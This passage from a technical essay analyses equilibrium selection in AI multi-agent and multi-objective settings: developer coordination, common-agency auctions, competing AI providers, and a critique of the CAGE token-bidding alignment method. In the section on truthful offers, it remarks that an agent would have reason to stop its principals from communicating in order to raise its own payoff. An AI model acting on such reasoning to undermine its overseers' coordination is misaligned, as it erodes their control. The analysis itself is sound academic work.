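The similar coordination rates are weak evidence of similar equilibrium selection. They average over six games, including one in which the players have opposite interests, and they do not show which equilibrium the players matched on. The differences in cooperation are only indirect evidence about selection, because defecting is the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, whatever the other player does. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, so Affonso has no data on how they would coordinate with each other, and each combination had only one trial.

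### When developers choose different criteria

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, explains why differences of this kind could be dangerous. He treats the release of AI systems as a game among their developers. Each developer chooses how its agent will behave, and the result depends on all the agents. Even if every developer trains its agent to play a reasonable and fair equilibrium, the agents may play their parts in different equilibria.

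In the checking game, for example, suppose one developer trains agents to play the payoff-dominant equilibrium and another trains them to play the risk-dominant one. Tested against copies of themselves, the first developer's agents earn 0.55 each and the second's earn 0.35, and neither kind has a reason to change. When the two kinds meet, the agent that checks earns −0.10 and its partner earns 0.50. Their total of 0.40 is lower than in either equilibrium (own calculation).

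The models in Malenfant's experiment could have this problem. If their rates of checking stayed the same with other partners, checking would be clearly worthwhile only with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8's rate is right at the threshold. With Muse Spark, an agent would earn 0.23 by checking and 0.43 by not checking (own calculation). The rates might well change in mixed pairs, so this is only an illustration.

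Clifton's example is a repeated game of Chicken, in which each player can press or yield and the worst result comes when both press. When player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. When player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2 (own calculation from his figures). If the game continues indefinitely, threats of punishment can sustain a huge range of agreements. The players might take turns, averaging 1.75 and 0.5. They might equalise their average payoffs at about 0.89 each, with player 1 yielding twelve times for every seven times that player 2 yields. Or they might maximise the total, with player 2 always yielding.

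Each of these is a defensible idea of fairness or efficiency, but they conflict. Suppose player 1's developer chose taking turns and player 2's chose equal payoffs. Over 38 rounds, player 1 would press 19 times and player 2 would press 24 times, so they would both press in at least 5 rounds (own calculation). Each agent might then treat the other's behaviour as a violation and start to punish it.

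Agents can also clash because they start from different beliefs. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another that doesn't know whether the threat is a real commitment. Suppose, for illustration, that the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in only if it thinks the probability that the commitment is real is above 20%. If the threatening agent believes the target puts that probability at 30%, it will commit. But if the target actually puts it at 10%, the target will refuse and the threat will be carried out, which is the worst result for both. If they had shared a starting probability, the threatening agent would have known that the target would refuse and would not have committed.

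Clifton proposes three remedies, which require different amounts of cooperation. The developers could build a single agent together, which would remove the problem, but he does not know how likely they are to do it. They could keep separate agents and agree on how all of them will behave, including how they will punish departures from the agreement. This still requires the developers to agree on one idea of fairness and coordinate closely on design. Or they could agree only on procedures for the most serious encounters, with a common standard for judging whether a proposal is fair and a common method for forming beliefs.

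The last remedy requires the least from developers, but it is incomplete. The agents cannot just report their beliefs and average them, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how credible it finds the threat. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a formula that turns evidence both agents can see into a shared probability. He leaves open how agents would decide when an encounter is serious enough to use the procedure. He also assumes that developers know each other's true payoffs and that the agents see themselves as playing the same game.

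A reader of Clifton's post objected that both problems are cases of a more general one, that an agent knows too little about its partner. On this view, developers should focus on making agents robust to unfamiliar partners. Such agents would avoid some of the worst clashes, but robustness can also lead them to the worse equilibrium. In the checking game, an agent that protects itself against an unknown partner does not check, and two such agents earn 0.35 each when they could have earned 0.55.

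## Several principals and one agent: the same objectives, three possible decisions

In a common-agency game, several principals offer rewards to one agent to influence its decision. Only the agent acts, whereas in a coordination game every player does. For example, a sales agent may work for several manufacturers, and a factory may pay taxes to both a state and a federal government. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the theory in two papers in 1986.

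### Offers for three actions

In Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), each principal offers a payment of zero or more for every action the agent might take. The principals know one another's values and make their offers at the same time. The agent then takes the action with the highest total payment minus any cost to the agent, and each principal pays what it offered for that action.

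Suppose an agent can take one of three actions, A, B or C, and has no preference among them. The principals could be helpfulness and harmlessness, with A as a full answer, B as a refusal and C as a partial answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to principal 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Value to principal 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Total value | 6 | 6 | 10 |

If each principal offers 6 for its favourite action and nothing for the others, both A and B are equilibrium outcomes, although each is worth only 6 in total. If principal 1 instead offers 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and principal 2 offers 0, 2 and 1, the compromise C is an equilibrium outcome and is worth 10 in total. We can check this by working out the least that principal 1 would have to pay for each action, given principal 2's offers (own calculation).

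| Action principal 1 could obtain | Payment against (0, 6, 0) | Net payoff | Payment against (0, 2, 1) | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Principal 1 already earns 0 with the first set of offers and 4 with the second, so it cannot gain by changing its offers. Principal 2's options are symmetric.

Both sets of offers leave the agent with a tie. With the first, A and B each pay the agent 6, and both principals earn 0 whichever it takes, so either choice is consistent with equilibrium. With the second, all three actions pay the agent 2, but only C is consistent with equilibrium. If the agent took A, principal 2 would earn nothing, and could earn almost 4 by offering slightly more than 1 for C. Bernheim and Whinston show that in equilibrium the agent always chooses the tied action with the highest total value. They attribute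 this to the assumption that money is infinitely divisible. If the smallest coin were 0.01, principal 1 could break the tie by offering 1.01 for C.

### Offers that nobody has to pay

A principal pays nothing for an action the agent does not take, so it can change its offer for that action at no cost as long as the agent's decision stays the same. But the offer still affects how much the other principal would have to pay to get that action.

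A is an equilibrium because neither principal offers anything for C, so either one would have to pay the whole 6 to get something it values at 5. A remains an equilibrium as long as neither offers more than 1 for C. If principal 1 offered 3, principal 2 could add slightly more than 3 and earn almost 2. But principal 1 earns 0 whether or not it makes that offer, so it has no particular reason to make it (own calculation).

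The agent also chooses C in many equilibria. Each principal can pay anything from 1 to 5 for C, provided that each also offers the sum of the two payments for its favourite action. For example, if both offer 3 for C and 6 for their favourites, each earns 2 and the agent receives 6. The values therefore do not determine which action the agent chooses or, if it chooses C, how the principals and the agent share the gains (own calculation).

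Bernheim and Whinston give the example of an auction of an object that can be split in two. One bidder values the first part at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8, and the other values them at 5, 6 and 7. Giving each bidder its preferred part would produce a total value of 12. Of the six equilibria they list, four are inefficient. In one of these, both bid only for the whole object, which the first bidder wins for 7. Neither bids for a part, because the other has not bid for the remaining part. Game theorists' standard way of allowing for rare mistakes does not remove the inefficient equilibria. Bernheim and Whinston expect the same difficulty if bidders are unsure of each other's values.

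### Truthful offers

Bernheim and Whinston propose a selection criterion based on truthful offers. A truthful offer pays, for each action, the principal's value minus one fixed margin, and never less than zero. If g(s) is the value of action s and n is the margin, the offer is

f(s) = max(g(s) − n, 0)

With a margin of 4, principal 1 offers 2, 0 and 1, as in the equilibrium with C above. If the principals choose margins n₁ and n₂, the agent receives 6 − n₁ for A, 6 − n₂ for B and 10 − n₁ − n₂ for C, so it takes C as long as neither margin is above 4. Each principal therefore raises its margin to 4 and stops there, because above 4 the agent would switch to the other principal's favourite. When there are two principals and the agent is indifferent between actions, there is exactly one set of truthful equilibrium offers. Each principal earns the highest total value minus the other principal's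 highest value for any action, which here is 10 − 6 = 4.

The paper proves that a principal always has a truthful offer among its best responses, whatever the other principals offer. It can keep its payment for the action the agent now takes and set its payments for the other actions so that its net payoff stays the same if the agent switches.

It also proves that at least one truthful equilibrium exists and that in every such equilibrium the agent takes an efficient action, meaning one with the highest total value after subtracting the agent's cost. Truthful offers reflect how much more each principal values one action than another, so an agent maximising its income takes all these differences into account.

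The strongest argument for truthful equilibria is that they are all coalition-proof, as Bernheim and Whinston prove. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no group of principals can make an agreement that benefits all its members and that would itself survive further agreements among some of them. The equilibrium with A is not coalition-proof, because the two principals could agree to make the truthful offers. This would raise each one's payoff from 0 to 4, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. Bernheim and Whinston also prove that every coalition-proof equilibrium has an efficient action and gives the principals the same payoffs as some truthful equilibrium.

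When the principals make truthful offers, the agent chooses the action that maximises an equally weighted sum. If a unit of payment from one principal affects the agent more than a unit from another, the weights are these effects. In the example, principal 1's payments would have to be more than five times as effective as principal 2's for the agent to choose A instead of C (own calculation).

The game does add a prediction about who pays. A principal with stronger preferences does not necessarily do better. If principal 1 valued A at 7 instead of 6, the agent would still choose C and principal 1 would still earn 4, but principal 2's payoff would fall from 4 to 3 and the agent's income would rise from 2 to 3 (own calculation).

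With more than two principals, truthful equilibria may not all give the same payoffs. In Bernheim and Whinston's three-principal example, the first action is worth 10 to each principal, the second is worth 16, 13 and 0, and the last is worth 0, 0 and 13. The agent takes the first action in every truthful equilibrium, and the third principal earns 1. The other two can split 17 in any way that gives neither more than 10.

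### Will principals make truthful offers?

A truthful offer is provably always a best response, but that gives a principal little reason to make one, because other offers may do equally well. In the equilibrium with A, truthfulness would require principal 1 to offer 5 for C as well as 6 for A, and it would earn 0 with or without the offer for C. To set the right margin in the truthful equilibrium, it would also have to know the other principal's values.

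Coalition-proofness gives a better reason, but only if the principals can communicate. Bernheim and Whinston suggest that truthful equilibria may be focal without communication because the offers are simple, but making only one offer is arguably simpler. Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, define a natural equilibrium as one in which each principal offers a positive payment for at most one action. An earlier version, *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, shows that a natural equilibrium always exists and is much easier to compute than a truthful one. In the A, B, C example, the natural equilibria are those in which each principal offers 6 for its favourite, so the outcome is A or B but never C (own calculation).

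In an experiment, Kirchsteiger and Prat had people play a common-agency game in which the natural and truthful equilibria predicted different actions. The natural equilibrium's action occurred in 65% of matches and the truthful equilibrium's in less than 5%. One game cannot show how often people make truthful offers in general, but the truthfulness criterion, which economists widely use to predict the effects of lobbying, predicted behavior in this game very poorly.

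The agent's interests also conflict with the criterion. In the example, the truthful equilibrium is payoff-dominant for the principals, but it gives the agent only 2, the least it receives in any pure equilibrium. The agent would receive 6 from outcome A or B (own calculation). An agent that could stop the principals from communicating would therefore have good reason to do so.

### Hidden actions and fines

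In *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), the principals no longer see the agent's action. They see only an outcome, such as sales, whose probabilities depend on that action. Payments can now be negative, so a principal can fine the agent as well as reward it. The agent may refuse to take part if the total offer is too low.

Fines let each principal cancel the others' offers. In the A, B, C example, suppose principal 2 offers 6 for B and nothing else. If fines were allowed, principal 1 could fine the agent 6 for taking B and offer a tiny reward for A. The agent would take A, and principal 1 would earn almost 6 instead of 0 (own calculation).

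This idea underlies the paper's main result about cost. In every equilibrium where the agent takes part, the principals' combined payments form the cheapest scheme that would induce it to take the equilibrium action. If a cheaper scheme existed, any principal could cancel the others' offers, put the cheaper scheme in place and keep the savings. The result does not apply to the menu auction, where payments cannot be negative. In the auction's truthful equilibrium, the agent receives 2 for C even though it would take C for nothing.

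The result about cost does not imply that the agent takes the best action. Suppose the principals make these offers, where a negative number is a fine (own calculation).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Principal 2 | −3 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −4 |

If the agent takes A, it receives nothing in total, which is the lowest possible cost. Each principal earns 3 and could not earn more from any other action. To get C, for example, a principal would have to offset the other's fine of 2, leaving it only 3 of the 5 that C is worth to it. This is therefore an equilibrium, although each would earn 5 if both dropped all their offers and the agent took C.

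To judge efficiency, *Common Agency* compares the equilibrium with what the principals would achieve by acting together. Their joint optimum is an equilibrium outcome in three cases:

- The agent is risk-neutral.
- The agent is risk-averse and has no preference between actions.
- The agent is risk-averse, and its preferred action is also the best one for the principals jointly.

In these cases, a strong equilibrium exists, and every strong equilibrium leads to the joint optimum. An equilibrium is strong if no group of principals can gain by changing their offers together. Ordinary equilibria may lead to other outcomes, as the example with fines shows, unless each action has only one cheapest payment scheme that induces it.

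Outside these cases, a risk-averse agent must usually bear some risk to have an incentive to take the right action. If its behaviour also varies smoothly with the payments, the joint optimum cannot be an equilibrium. In a model where the action is a level of effort, Bernheim and Whinston give conditions under which the agent works too little. Each of J principals takes account of only 1/J of the gain from more effort but the full extra cost of inducing it. But when the agent has only a few separate actions, the joint optimum can still be an equilibrium if it is much better than the alternatives.

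Bernheim and Whinston proved that an equilibrium with participation exists in some special cases, such as when a risk-averse agent has only two possible actions, but they found neither a proof that one always exists nor a counterexample. They also found that the principals' individual payoffs are almost completely undetermined, since each principal is only sure to earn what it would get if the agent refused to take part. Later work that cites these results may use different rules. For example, Chen and colleagues require each objective's incentive to lie between zero and its weighted score, so one objective cannot cancel another's incentive and the proof about cost does not apply.

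### A guarantee for every equilibrium

We can ask whether every equilibrium is good enough, instead of predicting which one will occur. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025) takes this approach to competition between AI providers. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. The providers have information about that state, and each has its own preferences about what the user does. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its system replies at every point in a conversation. The user sees these rules, talks to the systems and chooses the action that seems best.

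The key condition is that the user's interests lie close to the convex hull of the providers' interests, which is the set of all their weighted averages. There must be weights wᵢ, which are not negative and add up to one, and a constant c such that, for every action a and state y,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here Uᵢ is provider i's payoff, u is the user's payoff and ε is the largest error. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a doctor consults several systems, each of which favours treatments that work but also its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors a system, the biases can cancel in the average, even if nobody knows the weights.

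Collina and colleagues compare the user's payoff with what one perfectly aligned provider could achieve. If such a provider could always lead the user to the best action, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below this benchmark. The proof shows that if any one provider switched to the aligned provider's conversation rule, the user would do at least as well as the benchmark. In equilibrium no provider can gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise either. Apart from the constant, that average differs from the user's payoff by at most ε, so the user's payoff before the switch was at most 2ε below the benchmark.

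One of the paper's examples shows why competition matters. A judge, who is the user, must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor prefers convictions, the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, and the judge's payoff is the sum of theirs. The payoffs in this example are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer claims innocence for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

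This is not an equilibrium if the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor can raise his own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. The defence lawyer's payoff then falls from 1 to 2/3, but he can't prevent the judge from learning the truth (own calculation).

The convex-hull condition would not guarantee the user the best outcome in the A, B, C example. Suppose a user's interests are the exact average of the two principals' interests, so A, B and C are worth 3, 3 and 5 to the user. The condition holds exactly, but in the equilibrium with A the user gets 3 instead of 5. Neither principal can bring about C on its own without paying 6 (own calculation). A provider of information, by contrast, can improve the user's decision without paying anyone.

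The guarantee above assumes that an aligned provider could lead the user to exactly the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for users who report their beliefs honestly and are more likely to choose better actions, but don't always do so. This version requires only approximate learning, but the user's and providers' information must overlap in a certain way. Its bound can be very weak. With two actions, the proof may need 600 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure with 99% probability that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the correct values (own calculation). Real conversations might converge much sooner.

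In a more practical version, the user tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. In every equilibrium, the user is again at most 2ε below the benchmark, with no extra assumption about the information. If the user were doing worse than the benchmark, any provider could win the user by adopting an aligned provider's rule.

### Evidence for the condition

To test the convex-hull condition, Collina and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 reworded versions of a prompt and treated each version as a provider. The user's scores came from the same model with the original prompt for 1,000 ethical scenarios, and from average human ratings for films. The best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider's for ethics and 75% lower for films. For films, a simple average did worse than the best single provider. They also compared nine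 language models with human answers to opinion polls, and weighted combinations again matched people better than any single model.

These results support the idea that several imperfect models can surround a user's interests even when none matches them closely. But the theorem depends on the largest error, and the average error can be low even when the error is large in a case that matters. The tests also use scores and survey answers, which may not reflect what real providers want users to do.

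In a separate test, Collina and colleagues simulated the game in which the user selects one provider, with up to six providers and a few states and actions. They looked for the pure equilibrium that was worst for the user. The user's payoff there never fell below the theoretical bound, but sometimes equalled it. When the providers took turns improving their own payoffs, about a quarter of the provider groups in the film example reached an equilibrium that was better for the user than the worst one. The theorem sets a minimum for the user's payoff, but the payoff can still depend on which equilibrium occurs.

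The minimum applies only if the providers reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute, and keep to the conversation rules they announced. Most versions also assume that the user draws the right conclusions from everything the systems output.

### When users want different things

The original model has only one user, or many with the same interests. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different interests. The paper assumes that each provider's payoff is approximately a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's interests are close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern that user. Under these assumptions, if providers can give each user a different system, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned provider that has only the information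 all these providers share.

The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same system. Suppose there are 20 equally likely states, and two users each earn 1 for an action that matches the state, 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong action. Provider 1 earns 1/3 if user 1 matches the state and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users exchanged. (The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is from the paper.)

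If neither provider reveals anything, both users abstain and each provider earns 2/3. A provider that revealed the state would inform both users and earn only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. Both providers revealing the state is also an equilibrium, because neither alone can keep the users uninformed. The users earn 1 in this equilibrium and 0.1 under silence, but both providers prefer silence, so payoff dominance among the providers would select the equilibrium that is worse for the users (own calculation).

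With personalised systems, silence is no longer an equilibrium. Provider 1 can raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1 by informing only user 1, and provider 2 can do the same with user 2. When both compete this way, both users know the state and each provider earns only 1/3 (own calculation), less than the 2/3 it would earn if both stayed silent.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee when everyone gets the same system. There must be a group of providers whose interests are each close to a non-negative combination of the users' interests, and every user must have positive weight in at least one of these combinations. These providers must also be able to reveal everything they know. On opinion-poll data, Collina and colleagues found that the errors in meeting this condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker condition that suffices with personalised systems.

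## Objectives that bid for each token: a language model steered through an EPEC

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In CAGE (Common-Agency Games for Alignment), which Chen and colleagues propose, objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness bid for the next token, and their bids change these probabilities. The bidding happens while the model generates text, so a user can change the weights on the objectives without retraining anything.

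### The game at one token

For each objective, a reward model scores the candidate tokens, and the user gives the objective a weight. Weight times score is the token's value to that objective, v. The objective then offers an incentive y for each token, which must lie between zero and v. If Yᵢ is the total of all offers for token i, the model chooses that token with probability

πᵢ = π₀ᵢ · exp(Yᵢ/τ) / Z

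This is the formula for a single combined score, with the total offer in place of the score. Each objective sets its offers to maximise

u = Σᵢ πᵢ (vᵢ − yᵢ)

An objective gains when the model chooses tokens it values, but CAGE deducts whatever the objective offered for the chosen token. Nobody receives the deducted amount. A manufacturer that rewards a sales agent parts with money, whereas the deduction in CAGE is a design choice. It is the only reason for an objective to offer less than its full value. If all the objectives offered their full values, the model would follow the weighted sum.

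The objectives' offers take the model's response into account, so the game is an EPEC. Chen and colleagues also require the total offer to compensate for the model's move away from its base probabilities, but nonnegative offers always meet this requirement (own calculation).

The algorithm looks for an equilibrium at every token:

1. Start with some set of offers and calculate the model's probabilities.
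2. For each objective, find the best offers against the other objectives' offers from the previous round.
3. Add up the new offers and recalculate the probabilities.
4. If the result has changed by less than a set tolerance, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
5. After a maximum number of rounds, stop and report "No equilibrium point found".

### A case with two tokens

Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability and τ is 0.5. The first token is worth 4 to helpfulness and nothing to harmlessness. The second is worth 3 to harmlessness and nothing to helpfulness. Let p be the probability of the first token.

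If helpfulness raises its offer y for the first token by a tiny amount δ, it pays δ more whenever the model chooses that token, which costs pδ on average. The probability of the token rises by p(1 − p)δ/τ, and that extra probability is worth 4 − y per unit. The cost and the gain are equal when y = 4 − τ/(1 − p). In the same way, harmlessness offers 3 − τ/p. Putting both offers into the model's response gives

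ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p = 2

The left side rises steadily with p, so there is exactly one solution, at about 0.654 (own calculation).

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its favoured token | 4 | 3 |
| Offer | 2.55 | 2.24 |
| Margin kept | 1.45 | 0.76 |
| Probability of the token | 65.4% | 34.6% |
| Payoff | 0.95 | 0.26 |

The weighted sum would give the first token a probability of 88.1%. The game brings the two tokens' probabilities closer together because the stronger objective limits its offer more than the weaker one does. The model already chooses the stronger objective's token most of the time, so raising the offer subtracts more from that objective's payoff and can add less to the token's probability.

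### Why every best response is a truthful offer

The same comparison of cost and gain works for any number of tokens. Raising the offer for token i by δ costs πᵢδ and brings a gain of πᵢδ(vᵢ − yᵢ − u)/τ, since the extra probability comes from an average token, which earns the objective u. For every token the objective bids on, the two are equal when

vᵢ − yᵢ = u + τ

The objective offers nothing for tokens worth less than u + τ. This is exactly a truthful offer, with a margin of m = u + τ. The margin must satisfy

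Σᵢ πᵢ · max(m − vᵢ, 0) = τ

If the other objectives' offers stay fixed, the left side rises with m, so each objective has only one best response (own calculation).

In the common-agency games of the previous section, different equilibria depended on offers that nobody had to pay. In CAGE, any offer may have to be paid, because every candidate token has some chance of being chosen. In the example with actions A, B and C, the agent could take A or B because neither principal bid for the compromise C. If the agent instead responds by the formula above, with equal base probabilities, the only equilibrium gives C a probability of 69% at τ = 0.5 and 95% at τ = 0.1. The margins are 3.25 and 3.65, and they approach the truthful equilibrium's margin of 4 as τ approaches zero (own calculation).

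*Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) finds a similar effect in an economic model of two retailers that buy from one manufacturer. When the retailers know the manufacturer's costs, a range of outputs can occur in equilibrium, because each retailer's price schedule contains offers for quantities that the manufacturer will never choose. When the retailers are uncertain about the costs, the manufacturer might choose more of these quantities, and the range of equilibrium outputs narrows. As the range of possible costs grows without limit, every quantity occurs with some probability and a single robust equilibrium remains.

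### What bidding does to a compromise

Because the offers are truthful, the model at equilibrium behaves as if it were maximising a sum of scores, with each objective's score reduced by its margin and any negative result set to zero. The following example applies this to the question about poisonous gas from the first section, with weights of one half and whole outputs in place of tokens (own calculation for the game).

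| Output | Weighted sum, τ = 0.25 | Game, τ = 0.25 | Weighted sum, τ = 0.1 | Game, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 27% | 50% | 2% | 29% |
| Partial answer | 66% | 17% | 98% | 48% |
| Refusal | 7% | 33% | under 1% | 22% |
| Muddle | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The partial answer gets a low total offer because both objectives deduct a margin from their bids for it. At τ = 0.25, helpfulness deducts 1.24 and harmlessness deducts 1.00, so the total falls from 3 to 0.76. The refusal has only one bidder and loses only 1.5, leaving a total offer of 1.00. Each objective benefits if the other bids more for the compromise. There is one equilibrium, and a developer could calculate it exactly, but a user who asked the question several times would often get a full answer one time and a refusal the next.

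Bidding also protects less against very bad outputs than a weighted sum does. In a weighted sum, a token's probability shrinks exponentially as its score falls. In the game, the margin equation only ensures that a token worth D less than the margin has a probability of at most τ/D. Suppose harmlessness is the only objective, two tokens are equally likely in the base model, and one is worth 10 and the other nothing. At τ = 0.1, the model still chooses the worthless token about 1% of the time, because harmlessness offers less than the better token's full value. If it offered the full value, the model would practically never choose the worthless token (own calculation).

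### The five theorems

Chen and colleagues prove five theorems about the game and the algorithm.

| | Statement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | An equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium has the same policy and total offers | τ is positive and the base model gives every candidate token some probability |
| Theorem 2 | The algorithm's limit is a stationary point | The algorithm converges |
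| Theorem 3 | The equilibrium policy maximises the user's weighted score minus two penalties | Same as Theorem 1 |
| Theorem 4 | Small changes in the scores or base probabilities cause proportionally small changes in the policy | τ is above a certain bound, and small changes do not affect which offers are at their limits |
| Theorem 5 | Each objective's average regret tends to zero | Best responses are exact and the offers converge to the equilibrium |

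The proofs of Theorems 1 and 3 rely on results from Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency*, including the one that combined payments are always as low as possible. Those results require that a principal can cancel the others' offers with fines, which are negative offers, and CAGE does not allow these. In the two-token case, the objectives pay 2.44 on average. Offering 0.32 for the first token and nothing for the second would produce the same probabilities with an average payment of 0.21 (own calculation).

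### Does the game have only one equilibrium?

The proof of Theorem 1 defines a joint surplus, which is the objectives' total value minus the minimum cost of producing a policy. It treats an equilibrium as a policy that maximises this surplus, and shows that the surplus is strictly concave and so has only one maximum. The concavity argument is sound, but the maximum is not the equilibrium. In the two-token case, the joint surplus is highest at p = 0.5, while the equilibrium is at p = 0.654 (own calculation).

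The claim that an equilibrium exists is true, even though its proof is faulty. Each objective has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the others' offers, and the permitted offers form a compact, convex set. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a set of offers that are all best responses to one another (own calculation).

The equilibrium is also unique with two objectives, whatever the number of tokens. If objective 2 raises its margin slightly, objective 1's best margin changes by Q − P times as much. P is the probability that the model chooses a token that objective 2 bids on, and Q is the share of the sum in objective 1's margin equation that comes from those tokens. Q can be anything from 0 to 1, but P is strictly between them as long as objective 2 bids on anything. Each objective's best margin therefore changes by less than the other's margin did. The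 best responses contract, so there is one equilibrium, and the algorithm reaches it from any starting point. With only two tokens, the equilibrium is unique for any number of objectives, for a different reason. As a token becomes more likely, its supporters offer less and its opponents offer more, so only one probability is consistent with everybody's offers (own calculation).

Theorem 1 is false with three objectives and four tokens. In one counterexample, τ is 1 and the base model gives token W a probability of 91% and tokens X, Y and Z 3% each. W is worth 8 to every objective. X, Y and Z are each worth 9 to two objectives and 0 to the third, which is a different objective for each token. This game has at least three equilibria (own calculation).

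| | High bids | Middle | Low bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each objective's margin | 7.84 | 8.34 | 8.55 |
| Its offer for W | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Its offer for each favourite | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Probability of W | 62% | 73% | 80% |
| Each objective's payoff | 6.84 | 7.34 | 7.55 |

Each objective does better by avoiding the one token that is worthless to it, and both of its rivals bid for that token. When the rivals bid more, the objective gains more from raising its bids for its own favourites, each of which is worthless to one of the rivals. High bids therefore sustain each other, as do low bids. If only one rival changes its margin, the objective's best margin changes by less than the rival's did, but if both rivals change theirs by the same amount, it can change by more. Near the middle equilibrium, if both rivals raise their margins by 0.01, the third objective's best margin rises by 0.0115.

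All three objectives get a higher payoff at the equilibrium with low bids, so it is payoff-dominant, but the algorithm has no rule for selecting it. If the bids start at zero, they end at this equilibrium, and W has a probability of 80%. If they start at the objectives' full values, they end at the equilibrium with high bids, and W has a probability of 62%. Under the weighted sum, W would have a probability of more than 99.9% (own calculation).

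A smooth response by the model is thus enough to determine each objective's best offers. With two objectives it also determines the outcome, but with three the objectives' bids can still reinforce one another.

### What the equilibrium maximises

Theorem 3 is meant to show what a user gets from the game. With J objectives, it states that the equilibrium policy maximises

expected weighted score − Jτ · KL(π‖π₀) − J · c(π)

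where c(π) is the largest value of −τ · log(πᵢ/π₀ᵢ) over all tokens. Chen and colleagues interpret the last term as a safeguard that keeps the model from abandoning any of its base outputs.

This theorem is false even with two objectives. In the two-token case, the formula is highest at p = 0.5, which would mean that the objectives had no effect on the model at all (own calculation). Besides relying on cancelled offers, the proof makes a mistake in the algebra. It begins with a result from *Common Agency*, by which an equilibrium policy and total offer Y\* must maximise

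π · (Q + (J − 1)Y\* − JY)

over all policies π and total offers Y that would produce them, where Q is the combined weighted score. The proof drops the middle term, (J − 1)π · Y\*, as a constant because Y\* is fixed. But π varies, so the term varies with it.

This kind of problem is hard because the solution appears in its own objective function, so one has to find a Y\* that maximises the function when Y\* itself is put into it. Martimort and Stole (2012), in *Representing equilibrium aggregates in aggregate games with applications to common agency*, call this a self-generating maximisation program.

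If we restore the missing term and allow fines (negative offers), as Bernheim and Whinston do, the only solution is the weighted sum's policy, which would give the first token a probability of 88.1% (own calculation). Each objective could use fines to cancel its rivals' offers, so the competition would not change the outcome. CAGE therefore differs from a weighted sum only because it forbids negative offers, but the proofs of Theorems 1 and 3 use results that hold only when negative offers are allowed.

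### When the algorithm settles

Theorem 2 is correct, and it implies more in this game than it would in most EPECs, because every stationary point here is an equilibrium. Only one set of offers meets an objective's first-order conditions, and that set is its best response (own calculation). Hu and Ralph had to check whether the stationary points they found were equilibria, because in their game a bidder's profit could have several peaks.

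Both this theorem and Theorem 5 assume that the offers converge. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues state that offers starting near the equilibrium converge if the best responses shrink small errors around it. They add that the algorithm may not converge otherwise.

The algorithm can fail even when the objectives agree completely. Suppose three objectives all value the first of two tokens at 2 and the second at 0, with equal base probabilities and τ = 0.5. If nobody has made an offer, each objective's best offer is 0.40. Once all three make that offer, the other two offers are high enough that each objective's best response is to offer nothing. The probability of the first token alternates between 91.5% and 50%, and the algorithm stops with "No equilibrium point found". Yet there is exactly one equilibrium, where each objective offers 0.16 and the probability is 73%, whereas the generators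 that took turns in the congested electricity network cycled because they had no equilibrium to reach. The algorithm fails here because all three objectives respond at once. If they respond one after another, the offers converge (own calculation).

The regret in Theorem 5 is the difference between what an objective earned over many rounds and what it would have earned from the best fixed offer, given what the others did. Chen and colleagues bound this regret by a multiple of the offers' distances from equilibrium, summed over the rounds. If those distances shrink to zero, so does the average regret. This result is correct but adds little to the assumption that the offers converge. In the cycle just described, an objective earns 1.23 per round on average and could have earned 1.34 with a fixed offer of 0.1, so its average regret does not shrink to zero (own calculation).

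### Sensitivity to small errors

Reward models are noisy, so a developer would like to know that a small error in a score will have only a small effect. Theorem 4 promises this near an equilibrium if

τ > 2N²JR / (π̲(1 − (N − 1)π̲))

Here N is the number of candidate tokens, π̲ is a lower bound on their equilibrium probabilities, and R is an upper bound on the length of each objective's vector of v − y.

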